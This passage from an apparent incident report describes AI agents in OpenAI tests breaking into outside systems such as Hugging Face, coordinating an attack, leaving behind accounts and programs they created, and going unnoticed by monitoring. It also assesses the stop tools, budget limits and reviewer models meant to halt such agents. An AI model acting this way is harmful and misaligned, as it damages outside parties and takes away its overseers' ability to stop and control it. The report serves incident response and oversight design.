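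OpenAI says it is developing tools that let responders halt work across the company by type of workload, type of agent or test. These tools would cover most of the list above. It would also help if responders could select agents by what they have accessed, so that they could stop every agent that had read from the message board.

Before the responder confirms a stop command, the screen should show how many agents it will stop and what other work it will interrupt. Afterwards it should show how many agents have confirmed that they stopped, so that a responder who sees "1,187 of 1,200 stopped" knows to look for the other thirteen. The screen should also list accounts and programs the agents have created, because these can remain after the agents stop. The stop control has to run on machines the agents can't reach, since some of the agents had administrator access to the systems they ran on.

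A budget limit set beforehand can stop a group of agents even if nobody is watching. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every coordinator of the attack that Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity against Hugging Face had fallen sharply. OpenAI's staff did not yet know about the attack. Some agents had budgets large enough to run for days. Smaller budgets would have ended their part in the attack sooner, but would also have cut short honest work on hard tasks.

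### Evidence that the changes work

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because many agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. But OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour, so detecting the same incident is weak evidence that they would detect the next one. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate with the claim. An earlier page helps only if somebody acts on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

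OpenAI also tested the product safeguards it had left out of these tests. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run examined. The public product's instructions and software reduced agents' tendency to break into outside systems by more than a factor of 100. If 700 agents would otherwise have attacked, about seven would remain, which is far fewer to supervise, but in July a single agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others.

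The independent investigation did not confirm these results, because OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were outside its scope. The review that uncovered the Medicare breach does show that searching old records can find what live monitoring missed, though in that case it did so 54 days late. ITPro reports that OpenAI disclosed six more cases of misbehaving agents in September.

The tools for stopping whole groups are still in development, so they have no record of use in an emergency. OpenAI could test them by starting a thousand harmless agents across several tests and telling some to perform a forbidden but safe action, without informing the staff on duty. It could then measure how long it took before staff were first paged and before the agents were paused, and how many agents were still running afterwards.
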